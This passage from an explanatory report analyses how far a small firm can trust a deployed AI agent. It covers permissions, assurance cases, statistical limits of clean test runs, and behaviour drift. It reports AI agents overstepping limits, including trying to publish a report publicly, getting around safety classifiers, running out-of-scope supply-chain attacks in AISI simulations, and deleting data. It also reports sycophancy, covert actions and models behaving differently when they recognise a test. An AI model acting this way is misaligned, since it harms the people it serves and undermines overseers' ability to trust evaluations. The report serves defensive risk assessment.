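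Some of its customers do so. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto, a software company, who leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when he works on production systems. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, but their exceptions are sensible because such actions can do a lot of damage and are hard to undo.

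*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to repeated prompts was often an automated reviewer that users could barely influence. If the harness allows both, the small firm's owner could leave routine repository commands to a classifier and keep prompts for restarts, deployments and any email that promises money. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated approval fatigue under several assumptions and concluded that fewer prompts help only if the important ones remain.

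Those prompts should also be about decisions the owner is able to make. In Yan's study, a model reviewed the actions first and sent all seven cases of overreach to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time. If the agent's new code drops the last digit from every invoice, a prompt to approve its deployment won't help an owner who hasn't noticed the error. The classifier probably won't help either, because its rules cover destruction, leaks and missing consent, and the owner did ask for the deployment.

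## What evidence can support the trust that remains

Even with narrow permissions and a classifier reviewing its actions, the firm's agent can deploy a change that drops a digit from every invoice. Whether it does depends on how it tends to act. Employers have a similar problem with anyone they trust with the keys and the company card, so it makes sense to ask how much of their solution works for software.

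### The agent compared with an employee

Economists call this the principal–agent problem. A principal delegates decisions to an agent, usually a person, whose interests or information differ from the principal's. Jensen and Meckling, in *Theory of the Firm* (1976), divide the cost into the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on assurances, and a residual loss because the agent's decisions still differ from those best for the principal. The small firm's residual trust risk is much like this residual loss.

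A better contract can't remove the need for trust. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain that contracts leave gaps because nobody can foresee every situation, drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify some of the relevant facts. They argue that specifications of what an AI system should do have gaps for the same reasons. In their main example, a firm pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and one day a vase is in the way. The worker walks around it, though the contract doesn't mention vases, because law and custom supply an implied term against breaking things, and the worker might otherwise have to pay for the vase, lose the job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over.

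Today's language models are trained on a great deal of text about vases, and an agent can often state the implied term correctly. But it faces none of the worker's penalties, and it doesn't always act on the term. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, which the auto mode classifier blocked. Most employees would have known not to publish it there, even without a rule against it, and would have worried about their jobs if they had.

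*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) argues that firms can tolerate giving staff broad authority because many safeguards surround it, but that only some of those safeguards work for software. The table applies this argument to the small firm.

| Safeguard | With an employee | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | A second person signs large payments | Carries over: a separate account controls the backups and the tests |
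| Approval and supervision | A manager agrees to unusual steps | Carries over: the harness asks the owner or a classifier |
| Written procedures | Staff follow them, mostly | Carries over where software can enforce them |
| Career and reputation | Misconduct can cost the employee a job and a reference | No equivalent for the agent, though its developer can lose customers |
| Professional duty | Training and a professional body support it | Training may produce similar behaviour, but no professional body enforces it |
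| Liability | A court can punish the employee or order them to pay | The agent has nothing to lose, so the firm bears the loss unless a supplier pays |

The comparison favours the agent in some respects. It doesn't want money or revenge, so the firm can worry less about theft. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that an AI system and its designer in principle share a goal, and that conflict arises when the reward used in training differs from what people want. They also draw on a finding from economics that rewarding an easily measured task can reduce effort on one that is harder to measure, as when teachers paid by test scores teach to the test. Finishing a coding task is easier to measure than restraint, which may be one reason some agents are overeager.

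There is also more evidence about a widely used model than about most job applicants, since thousands of firms may be running it, but this evidence is hard to interpret.

### An assurance case for the firm's agent

Engineers who have to justify relying on a system often write an assurance case. It states a claim about the system, an argument for the claim, the evidence for each step of the argument, and the assumptions the evidence depends on. Writing down the assumptions lets the owner notice when the case is no longer valid.

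Suppose the owner's claim is that the agent may answer customers, deploy tested changes and restart the product without asking first, and that the firm should expect less than one serious harmful action a year. The case might look like this:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| No single action can ruin the firm | The scopes of the tokens, and a practice run at restoring a backup | The agent can't reach a stronger credential |
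| Strangers' emails rarely steer the agent | Prompt-injection tests of the model | Real attacks resemble the tested ones |
| The agent rarely does serious harm on its own | The developer's monitoring, and the owner's record of past work | Somebody would have noticed the failures |
| The firm can undo most of what goes wrong | Earlier corrections and restored versions | Somebody checks in time |

The first step rests on facts the owner can inspect. The second and third are about behaviour, and much of the evidence for them is the absence of failures.

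The owner also has to check that the evidence measures the right thing. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, followed a woman without software training who used coding agents to build and run a platform for a healthcare practice. She set up tests, monitors and reviewing agents, and several of them misled her. Some monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure, and a report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result. Her best response was to recreate a known fault deliberately to see whether the test caught it. This is one case, and she helped create the process she was describing, but the small firm's owner is in a very similar position.

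### What a run without failures shows

Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

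p ≈ 3/n

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) credits this bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. By the exact formula, ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 trials with no failures.

None of the 720 attacks in the Trajectory Labs test succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be 3/720, or about 0.4%. But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each, and a model that ignores a hostile email once will probably ignore the same email again. If the repeats add no information, there are only 72 independent trials and the bound is 3/72, or about 4%.

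The truth is probably somewhere in between. Statisticians often estimate the effective number of trials as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of repeats and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ were 0.5, the 720 attempts would be equivalent to about 131 independent ones, and the bound would be 2.3%. A test with no successes gives no way to estimate ρ, but results from another benchmark suggest that repeats are somewhat correlated. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) puts the chance of a successful attack on Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.5% for a single attempt and 5.5% within 15 attempts. If the 15 attempts were independent, the chance would be about 7%.

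If the firm receives one hostile email a week, a 4% success rate would mean about two successful attacks a year, and a 0.4% rate about one every five years. So the evidence supports the owner's claim if all 720 attempts count, but not if only the 72 scenarios do. Both rates are upper bounds, and the true rate could be far lower.

The owner's record is weaker evidence than it seems. At 200 actions a day, a month without a problem gives 6,000 clean actions. Even if they were all independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be one in 2,000 actions, or one failure every ten days. This bound also assumes that the owner would have noticed every failure. If the owner notices only a share s of failures, the bound over n actions rises to 3/(ns), so noticing half would double it to one failure every five days.

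Developers have much more data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring of its internal use caught attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely attempts to access a service illegitimately. The attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task and occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). At 200 responses a day, a rate just under 0.01% would mean about one attempt every 50 days. The figure is useful because it comes from real work, but it counts only what the monitoring caught, and Anthropic's staff may give clearer instructions than a busy owner does.

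### Rare failures and unfamiliar work

Some failures are too serious for a bound of one in 2,000 to be reassuring. To show that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 actions, the owner would need about 300,000 actions without one, which would take more than four years at the firm's current pace. Kaur audited eight sets of safety tests and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

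Clean results also make it hard to choose between models. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 runs per model typically produce no failures, so they can't show whether extra safety training made failures rarer. Its method reverses the effect of that training to make the failure common, measures the failure rate under those conditions, and uses the result to estimate the original rate. This requires access to the model's internal probabilities, so developers would have to do it.

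The owner can still learn more from a few trials by choosing them well. In Kaur's analysis, a test is informative if an unsafe system would usually fail it and a safe one would usually pass. If an unsafe system failed 90% of the time and a safe one 10%, one clean trial would provide as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts aimed at a harm that occurs once in a thousand. These numbers are illustrative, and such a test is difficult to design. But the owner could send the agent a fake supplier email with new bank details, which would probably reveal more than another week of routine mail.

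Test results offer little support for trust if the test tasks differ from the firm's work. Kaur says that, besides having a large enough sample, the test inputs should resemble those in real use, and passing should reflect a general property rather than familiarity with those particular prompts. The owner can learn little from a benchmark with tidy instructions about how the agent will handle a vague one like "sort out the Henderson thing". A fixed set of scenarios also doesn't test the agent against attackers who adapt.

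### Models that recognise tests

Even a large and realistic test can mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Apollo Research and OpenAI (2025) trained models to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information. The rate of covert actions for OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often reasoned that they were being tested, and this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour. The researchers couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

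Newer models are better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of tests and real conversations and asked which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. The benchmark measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it would think about this unprompted or act on it.

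Evidence on how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line in the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

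OpenAI found that models can also behave worse in tests than in real use, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex. Every model did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The model's belief about the purpose of the test mattered most. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% when they took it for a test of resisting prompt injection, presumably because they treated the warning as an attack. The test and real cases were only approximately matched.

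*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

Developers could help by reporting how much awareness of being tested changes each model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's analysis connected this awareness to a concrete choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But according to cheema, Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the awareness made the behaviour look better or worse, or by how much.

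The owner can't correct a test result by adding a margin for the model recognizing the test, because even the direction of the error is uncertain. More trials of the same kind won't help, because they narrow the estimate of how the model behaves in tests, not how it behaves at the firm. Records of real work are less affected by this problem, so the owner's small, imperfect record is more valuable than its size suggests.

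### Whether to rely on the model's alignment at all

Because the evidence is so uncertain, one could design the whole system as though the model were untrustworthy. OpenClaw's advice to consider the model last comes close to this, as does David C's advice to assume that an attacker will do the worst the tools allow. This is a strong approach because a token that can't delete databases protects the firm whichever model it uses, even one that behaves well only in tests. The owner can also confirm the token's limits in an afternoon, whereas confirming that the model rarely fails might take years.

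Taken literally, though, this approach would leave the firm without a useful agent. One of the agent's main jobs is answering customers, and nobody would let an untrustworthy correspondent write to them in the firm's name. Once the agent has the authority to do that job, the owner relies to some extent on its behaviour, which differs a great deal between models. On the benchmark that Schneier discusses, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. An owner who ignored this difference because models are untrustworthy in general would accept ten times the risk for no benefit to security.

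Defenders of the stricter approach can reply that good scores tempt people to hand over more authority. This is a real danger, especially after a few quiet months. Still, the two positions conflict much less once the owner separates harms by size. For attacks by email, a rough calculation is

expected yearly loss = hostile emails per year × success rate × loss per success

With one hostile email a week, a 4% success rate and a loss of $500 each time an attack succeeds, the expected loss is about $1,000 a year. The owner may well accept that in return for the time saved, and existing tests partly support the figure. But if a successful attack could leak the whole customer database and cost $500,000, the success rate would have to be below about one in 26,000 to keep the expected loss to $1,000 a year. Showing this would take some 78,000 independent trials without a successful attack, which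 is more than any test of the firm's agent is likely to provide.

The owner should therefore treat the model as untrustworthy when deciding which disasters the permissions must rule out. Evidence about its behaviour can then help the owner decide whether to accept the smaller harms that remain, and which model to use. The arithmetic depends on guesses about the number of attacks and the size of the losses, but only very large errors in those guesses would make the $500,000 case look like the $500 one.

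All of this evidence is about a particular agent. Anthropic states that, unless it says otherwise, the evaluations in its Opus 5 system card used the final snapshot of the model with its safeguards. Even with the same model, the small firm's agent has a different harness, so it differs from the tested system from the first day. Shajari distinguishes evidence that is valid from evidence that still applies, and a sound test of last month's agent may no longer apply to this month's. The owner chose the model by name in a configuration file, and the assurance case depends on that name still referring to the model that passed the tests.

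## How a deployed agent's behaviour changes

The model name in the firm's configuration file identifies a service, and the provider controls what that service returns. Even if the owner leaves the file alone for a year, the agent could start answering customers differently. Changes to the harness, the agent's memory or the firm's circumstances can also alter what the agent does with the same credentials.

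We can describe an agent's behaviour by the probability P(a | s) that it takes action a in situation s. For example, s could be a customer asking for a refund, and a could be promising one without asking the owner. Behaviour drift is a change in P(a | s) over time. The agent can refuse a refund on Monday and promise one on Tuesday even if P(a | s) never changes.

### Random variation between identical runs

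Language models normally choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Even at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most probable token, the same prompt often gives different answers. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on which other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost tied, this difference can change which one the model chooses, and everything after it may then differ.

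Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts to two small models 20 or 30 times each. At temperature 0, the number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI serves (about seven answers in 30 runs), and 9% for a Llama model running on Nicholson's own hardware (about three in 30). At temperature 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer. But Nicholson measured only wording, so a paraphrase counted as a different answer. An agent that words an email in seven ways may still make the same decision each time.

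The firm's owner can easily mistake random variation for drift. Suppose the agent mishandles refund requests at a constant rate of one in 50. It handles 20 requests in March without a mistake, then gets two of 20 wrong in April. The chance of at least two mistakes in 20 requests is about 6%, so an owner who watches 17 such kinds of task should expect about one of them to show two or more mistakes in any given month, even if nothing has changed.

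### The same model, served differently

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) uses the term "version drift" for cases where a model's name and weights (the numbers that training produced) stay the same but the provider changes how it serves the model. For example, the provider might change its servers, safety filters or default settings.

Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of such a case in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). In August and early September 2025, three faults in its infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse:

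- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a coming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change to the distribution of traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.
- From 25 August, a misconfiguration on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who asked a question in English got a few Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
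- A change deployed in the same week exposed a fault in a compiler, which sometimes caused the software to discard the most probable token.

The routing fault affected users unevenly. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong kind of server, their later requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted. So the owner of one firm could have had poor results for a fortnight while another owner, with the same model and settings, noticed nothing. Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

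These were accidents, but providers also make such changes on purpose. Facchini examined the public documents of six companies in October 2026 and found two that acknowledge version drift. OpenAI states in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year, which can alter the output of the same model. Anthropic documents that its model Fable 5 returned to service on 1 July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter. A filter like this could affect the small firm if, for example, a customer reported a security hole in the product and the agent could no longer help fix it.

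A pinned model name, which refers to a fixed version, only partly protects against changes in an agent's behaviour. Facchini found that four of the companies offer pinned names, but that only Anthropic promises without qualification that the model itself will stay the same. That promise does not cover changes to infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings.

### A different model under the same name

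Product drift occurs when the provider replaces, redirects or withdraws the model behind a name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) provided the first well-known measurements of such a change. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 got much better at this. GPT-4 also answered fewer sensitive questions but improved at questions that require combining several facts. Both models made more formatting mistakes when writing code.

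A formatting mistake could easily make an agent's software fail, even if the model was as good at programming as before. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found signs that GPT-4 had become worse at following users' instructions, and they suggest this as a common factor behind many of the changes. They also measured how often the same version gave a different answer when asked the same question again. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports these rates as 2.8% and 7.0%, which are far too low to explain a fall of 33 percentage points.

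*ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT month by month and found that its scores changed in steps. On a reading comprehension test, its score fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. On an emotion recognition test, it rose from 24.90% in June to 28.88% in July, then fell to 25.10% in September. The stepwise pattern suggests that scores changed when the provider released new versions and stayed fairly stable between releases. Stable scores in one month are therefore little evidence to the agent's owner that behaviour will stay the same in the next.

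Later work has produced mixed results. Facchini cites a study of 18 biases in managerial decisions, in which an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 gave largely consistent answers. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same model name, which OpenAI can switch to updated versions. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

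The best-documented case is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked helpful separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

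In OpenAI's checks, the update's scores on standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery and released the update anyway. The name in ChatGPT's menu was GPT-4o throughout. An agent with the same tendency to flatter could cost the small firm money, because it might agree too readily with a customer who insists that the firm owes them a refund.

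Sometimes the provider announces the replacement, but not where the owner would see it. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Facchini found the redirect in Google's changelog, but reports that such a change can't be detected from a model's answers. An owner who had tested Gemini 3.7 Flash in September would have been using a different model by the middle of October.

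### Four models a year later

Facchini tested how long the result of an audit stays true. In a simulated venture capital fund, models read a startup's pitch and a founder's profile, decided whether to invest, and chose an amount in euros. The pitch stayed fixed while the founder's name and university varied. This gave 216 profiles, and each model assessed each profile 25 times per pitch. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, in September 2026 and again five weeks later. The last round added five pitches, and the three rounds took 248,400 calls in total.

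Every model preferred founders from Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua to founders from three less prestigious universities. This preference was useful because it was large and present in every model, so a change in it would be visible. Facchini doesn't claim that it is unfair. The measure of the preference is Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' average amounts divided by the standard deviation of the amounts.

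By September 2026, Facchini could access only one of the four original models in the same way as before. The table shows what happened to each model and gives the preference in Cohen's d and in euros.

| Model audited in September 2025 | What happened to it | Preference in 2025 | Preference in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Still available under the same name, with shutdown set for January 2027 | 0.47 (€16,950) | Same name: 0.37 (€12,966). Successor, GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.34 (€24,987) |
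| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | Shut down on 1 June 2026 | 0.42 (€32,141) | Successor, Gemini 3.7 Flash: 0.41 (€21,051) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Withdrawn in May 2026 from the hosting service Facchini used | 0.24 (€31,421) | Successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 0.77 (€75,055) |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Retired on 31 May 2026 | 0.23 (€24,084) | Successor, Mistral Large 2512: 0.51 (€19,691) |

GPT-4.1 kept about four fifths of its preference. Facchini checked the 2026 prompts against the saved 2025 prompts and found them identical byte for byte, so the wording didn't cause the change. Ordinary variation probably didn't cause it either, because the repeat five weeks later gave 0.38, almost the same as in September.

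The fall from 0.47 to 0.37 is statistically significant if each call counts as a separate observation. But the audit used only 36 founder names, and when Facchini treated the names as the units, the fall was no longer significant. A joint test of all nine measured effects, covering gender, origin and the university's country, found a difference between the two years even on this stricter basis. So there is good evidence that GPT-4.1's overall pattern changed, but weaker evidence that any single effect did.

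The cause is unknown. OpenAI might have changed how it served the model, or replaced the model behind the name, and Facchini could not use the answers to tell these possibilities apart. In 2025, Facchini's software also didn't record which model had answered, so the claim that it was GPT-4.1 depends on the code that sent the requests.

All four successor models favoured the same group as their predecessors. The size of the preference is harder to compare, because Mistral's more than doubled in Cohen's d while falling in euros. The newer Mistral model chose amounts that varied much less, so a smaller gap in euros produced a larger d. DeepSeek's older model funded the two groups at similar rates, 7 percentage points apart, but gave elite founders more money. Its newer model gave funded founders more similar amounts but funded elite founders far more often, with a gap of 33 percentage points.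 An auditor who checked only the amounts given to funded founders would have concluded that DeepSeek's bias had shrunk.

Only OpenAI's old and new models were tested on the same day. For the other three, the tests were a year apart, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the new model from the effect of time.

Some models also changed within five weeks. Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, even though the model name returned with each answer stayed the same, and this change held up under the stricter test. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had changed almost as much between the two halves of its September run, so Facchini attributes the fall to the model's general instability. Each model had only one repeat, so its normal variation is unknown.

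The venture fund's model had no tools and no memory between calls, so these results concern its judgement, not how it would act with real credentials. But the small firm's agent also makes judgements, such as which customer deserves a discount. If Facchini's pattern applies there, the owner could expect a new model to share the old one's general tendencies, but couldn't assume that it would make errors at the same rate or in the same places.

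### An upgrade that changed how an agent used its access

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's programs depend on. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra a security task with a limited scope and recorded whether it attacked software outside that scope. The test ran in a simulation, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally block such activity, were off.

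According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed an out-of-scope attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. After AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally completed out-of-scope attacks.

OpenAI describes the same upgrade as an improvement and considers Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's figures and criticises the company's launch announcement for leaving out the independent results.

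| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed an attack outside the scope | 0% | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | not given | 48% | 0% |

Both results could be right, because the tests used different tasks and an upgrade can make an agent more careful in some situations and less careful in others. AISI's main reservation about its own result is that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. AISI still thinks Astra might try the same thing outside a simulation. This is plausible, because AISI had earlier disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated Anthropic's Mythos 5 over that incident.

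In the Astra test, Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked, so the reply had no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The owner of a small firm might have a similar reply in the harness, written so that the agent doesn't sit idle overnight.

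An upgrade can also let an agent do more with the access it already has. In a later AISI test, models had to take over a hardened simulated company network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models were following instructions, so the results are evidence of ability, not inclination. No security staff were watching the network, and a configuration mistake made part of the attack easier. Even so, a barrier that stops an owner's current agent may not stop its replacement.

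### Changes to the harness, the prompt and the tools

A harness update can change the system prompt, tool descriptions or default permissions without changing the model. For example, when Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, commands that would have waited for the user's approval began to run once a classifier approved them. An owner who installs updates automatically could get a change like this overnight.

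Changing only the prompt can change an agent's advice. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, Brennan and Cheong (2026) built 17 characters with the same model, tools and memory settings, and gave each one a different written description. All the characters answered verifiable questions correctly, but their advice differed more. When asked about a colleague who takes credit for the user's work, an earnest character and a sceptical one both suggested a calm conversation, in nearly the same words, but the sceptical one also advised collecting evidence and then going to the manager.

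This is a case study of a few conversations, but it suggests how the effects of a prompt change could go unnoticed. If the owner of the small firm edits the prompt to make the agent friendlier, a few factual questions will probably show that it's as accurate as before, but not whether it gives way more readily in a dispute. In peralice's experiment, a single line about a benchmark greatly reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 but hardly affected the previous version. A prompt that the owner tuned for one model may therefore work differently with the next.

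Even rewording a request without changing its meaning affects the output. When Nicholson replaced some words with synonyms at temperature 0, the share of distinct answers from GPT-4o mini rose from 24% to 57%. This result also measures changes in the answers' wording, not in decisions.

Tools affect an agent's behaviour because the model reads their results. Suppose that, to save money, an update makes the mail tool return only the first 2,000 characters of each message instead of the whole message. The agent would then miss a condition at the bottom of a long contract. Its model and instructions would not have changed, and the firm's log would show the same call to the same tool.

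### Memory and long sessions

Many harnesses let an agent save notes, then add those notes to the prompt in later sessions, so the owner doesn't have to explain twice who the accountant is. But a note can turn one decision into a habit. If the owner once approves a $40 refund without discussion, the agent might record that small refunds don't need approval, and act on this for months. A hostile email can also affect later sessions if the agent copies part of it into its notes. After a year, the firm's agent will have read a large amount of text that the provider didn't have when testing the model.

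Memory can also make a model's faults worse. When OpenAI investigated the GPT-4o update, it found that users' saved memories sometimes increased the model's flattery, although it had no evidence that they did so in general.

Within a single session, the model chooses each step from all the text so far. The owner's instructions might take up 500 tokens, which is half of the context after 1,000 tokens and 0.5% after 100,000. The agent's earlier actions are also part of that text, and models tend to continue patterns, so an agent that has skipped a test three times may be more likely to skip it again.

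*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents kept to a goal when they were later exposed to competing objectives. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. All the models drifted to some degree, and they drifted more as they became more inclined to copy patterns from the growing context. These models are several generations old, so the figures probably don't apply to current ones, though the mechanism could.

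Other researchers study persona drift, in which a model gradually departs from the character that its developer or operator gave it. Brennan and Cheong summarise work by Lu and colleagues (2026), who found a direction in a model's internal activity that indicates how closely it is keeping to its default role as an assistant. Movement away from that role predicted persona drift and sometimes accompanied undesirable behaviour. Models with an assigned character can also slip back towards the default assistant during a long exchange. This second kind of drift may matter more to the small firm, because an agent told to be guarded with suppliers could become as accommodating as any other assistant by the fortieth message of a negotiation.

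When a session outgrows the model's context window, many harnesses replace the older text with a summary written by the model, which is called compaction. Anything the summary omits no longer affects the agent. Summer Yue blamed compaction when her agent deleted her emails. By her account, the agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and her instruction to wait for confirmation was lost. Nobody seems to have confirmed this independently, but it would explain why the agent's good behaviour on the test inbox didn't predict its behaviour on the real one.

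Starting a new session clears an agent's context but not its saved notes. In a review of work on agents that run continuously, Nicholson lists as an open question whether their behaviour eventually settles down or continues to get worse.

### A changed environment around the same agent

Yue's agent also met a new environment, since it moved from a small inbox to a large one. An agent can become more harmful in this way even if P(a | s) is the same for every situation s. Let w(s) be the share of the agent's work that consists of situation s. Its overall rate of harmful actions is then

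Σ w(s) × P(harmful action | s)

where Σ means adding up over all situations. Suppose that 5% of the firm's mail concerns disputes, and that the agent mishandles 4% of those and 0.1% of everything else. It mishandles about 0.3% of all mail. Then the firm raises its prices, and disputes grow to 25% of the mail. The overall rate rises to about 1.1%, although the agent would treat any given email exactly as before.

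Strictly speaking this isn't behaviour drift, because the agent acts the same way in the same kind of situation. But the owner may not be able to tell the difference, since "a customer writes about an invoice" can describe both an ordinary query and the start of a dispute. The remedy is also different, because going back to last month's model wouldn't help. The owner would have to stop giving the agent disputes or improve how it handles them.

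Facchini's last round gives some idea of how much the situation matters. Within two days, six models assessed startups in six industries, with the same founders. The preference for elite universities was clearly present in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and industry, but its size varied widely. Excluding GPT-5.6 Sol, whose preference disappeared in one industry, each model's largest preference was 1.6 to 2.7 times its smallest. By comparison, GPT-4.1's preference in 2025 was about 1.3 times its preference a year later. All the models assessed the industries in the same order, so changes during the run could explain part of the variation. Still, for these models, a change of industry seems to have mattered at least as much as a year of changes by the provider.

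Other people change the environment as well. Attackers learn which emails work and send more of them, so a model that resisted every hostile email in July may face more effective ones in December. A supplier might start using an agent that writes longer messages with more instructions. The PocketOS agent was doing a routine task when it encountered a credential mismatch, and its behaviour on days without one was a poor guide to what it would do next.

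A change in the environment can also make the same behaviour less harmful. Railway now delays deletions made through its API, so if an agent sent the same request that erased PocketOS's data, the owner would have time to reverse it.

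## Detecting a change in behaviour

If the firm's agent handles one refund strangely, the owner can't tell from that alone whether the agent has changed. They need to measure its behaviour before and after, and to know how large the measurement error is. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes the general approach, which is to choose a score for the behaviour that matters, estimate how the score normally varies, and raise an alarm when it departs from normal for long enough. The owner of the small firm could do it like this:

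1. Collect a fixed set of tasks, such as 60 old emails and bug reports, and write down what counts as a failure on each. The agent works on copies of the mailbox and the repository.
2. Run every task several times with the current agent. The results are the baseline. Save them with the model name, the harness version, the prompt and the settings.
3. Run the same tasks again later, in the same way.
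4. Test whether the failure rates differ by more than chance would explain.
5. Follow a rule, written in advance, for what happens if they do. For example, the agent might lose its right to deploy code until the owner has looked into it.

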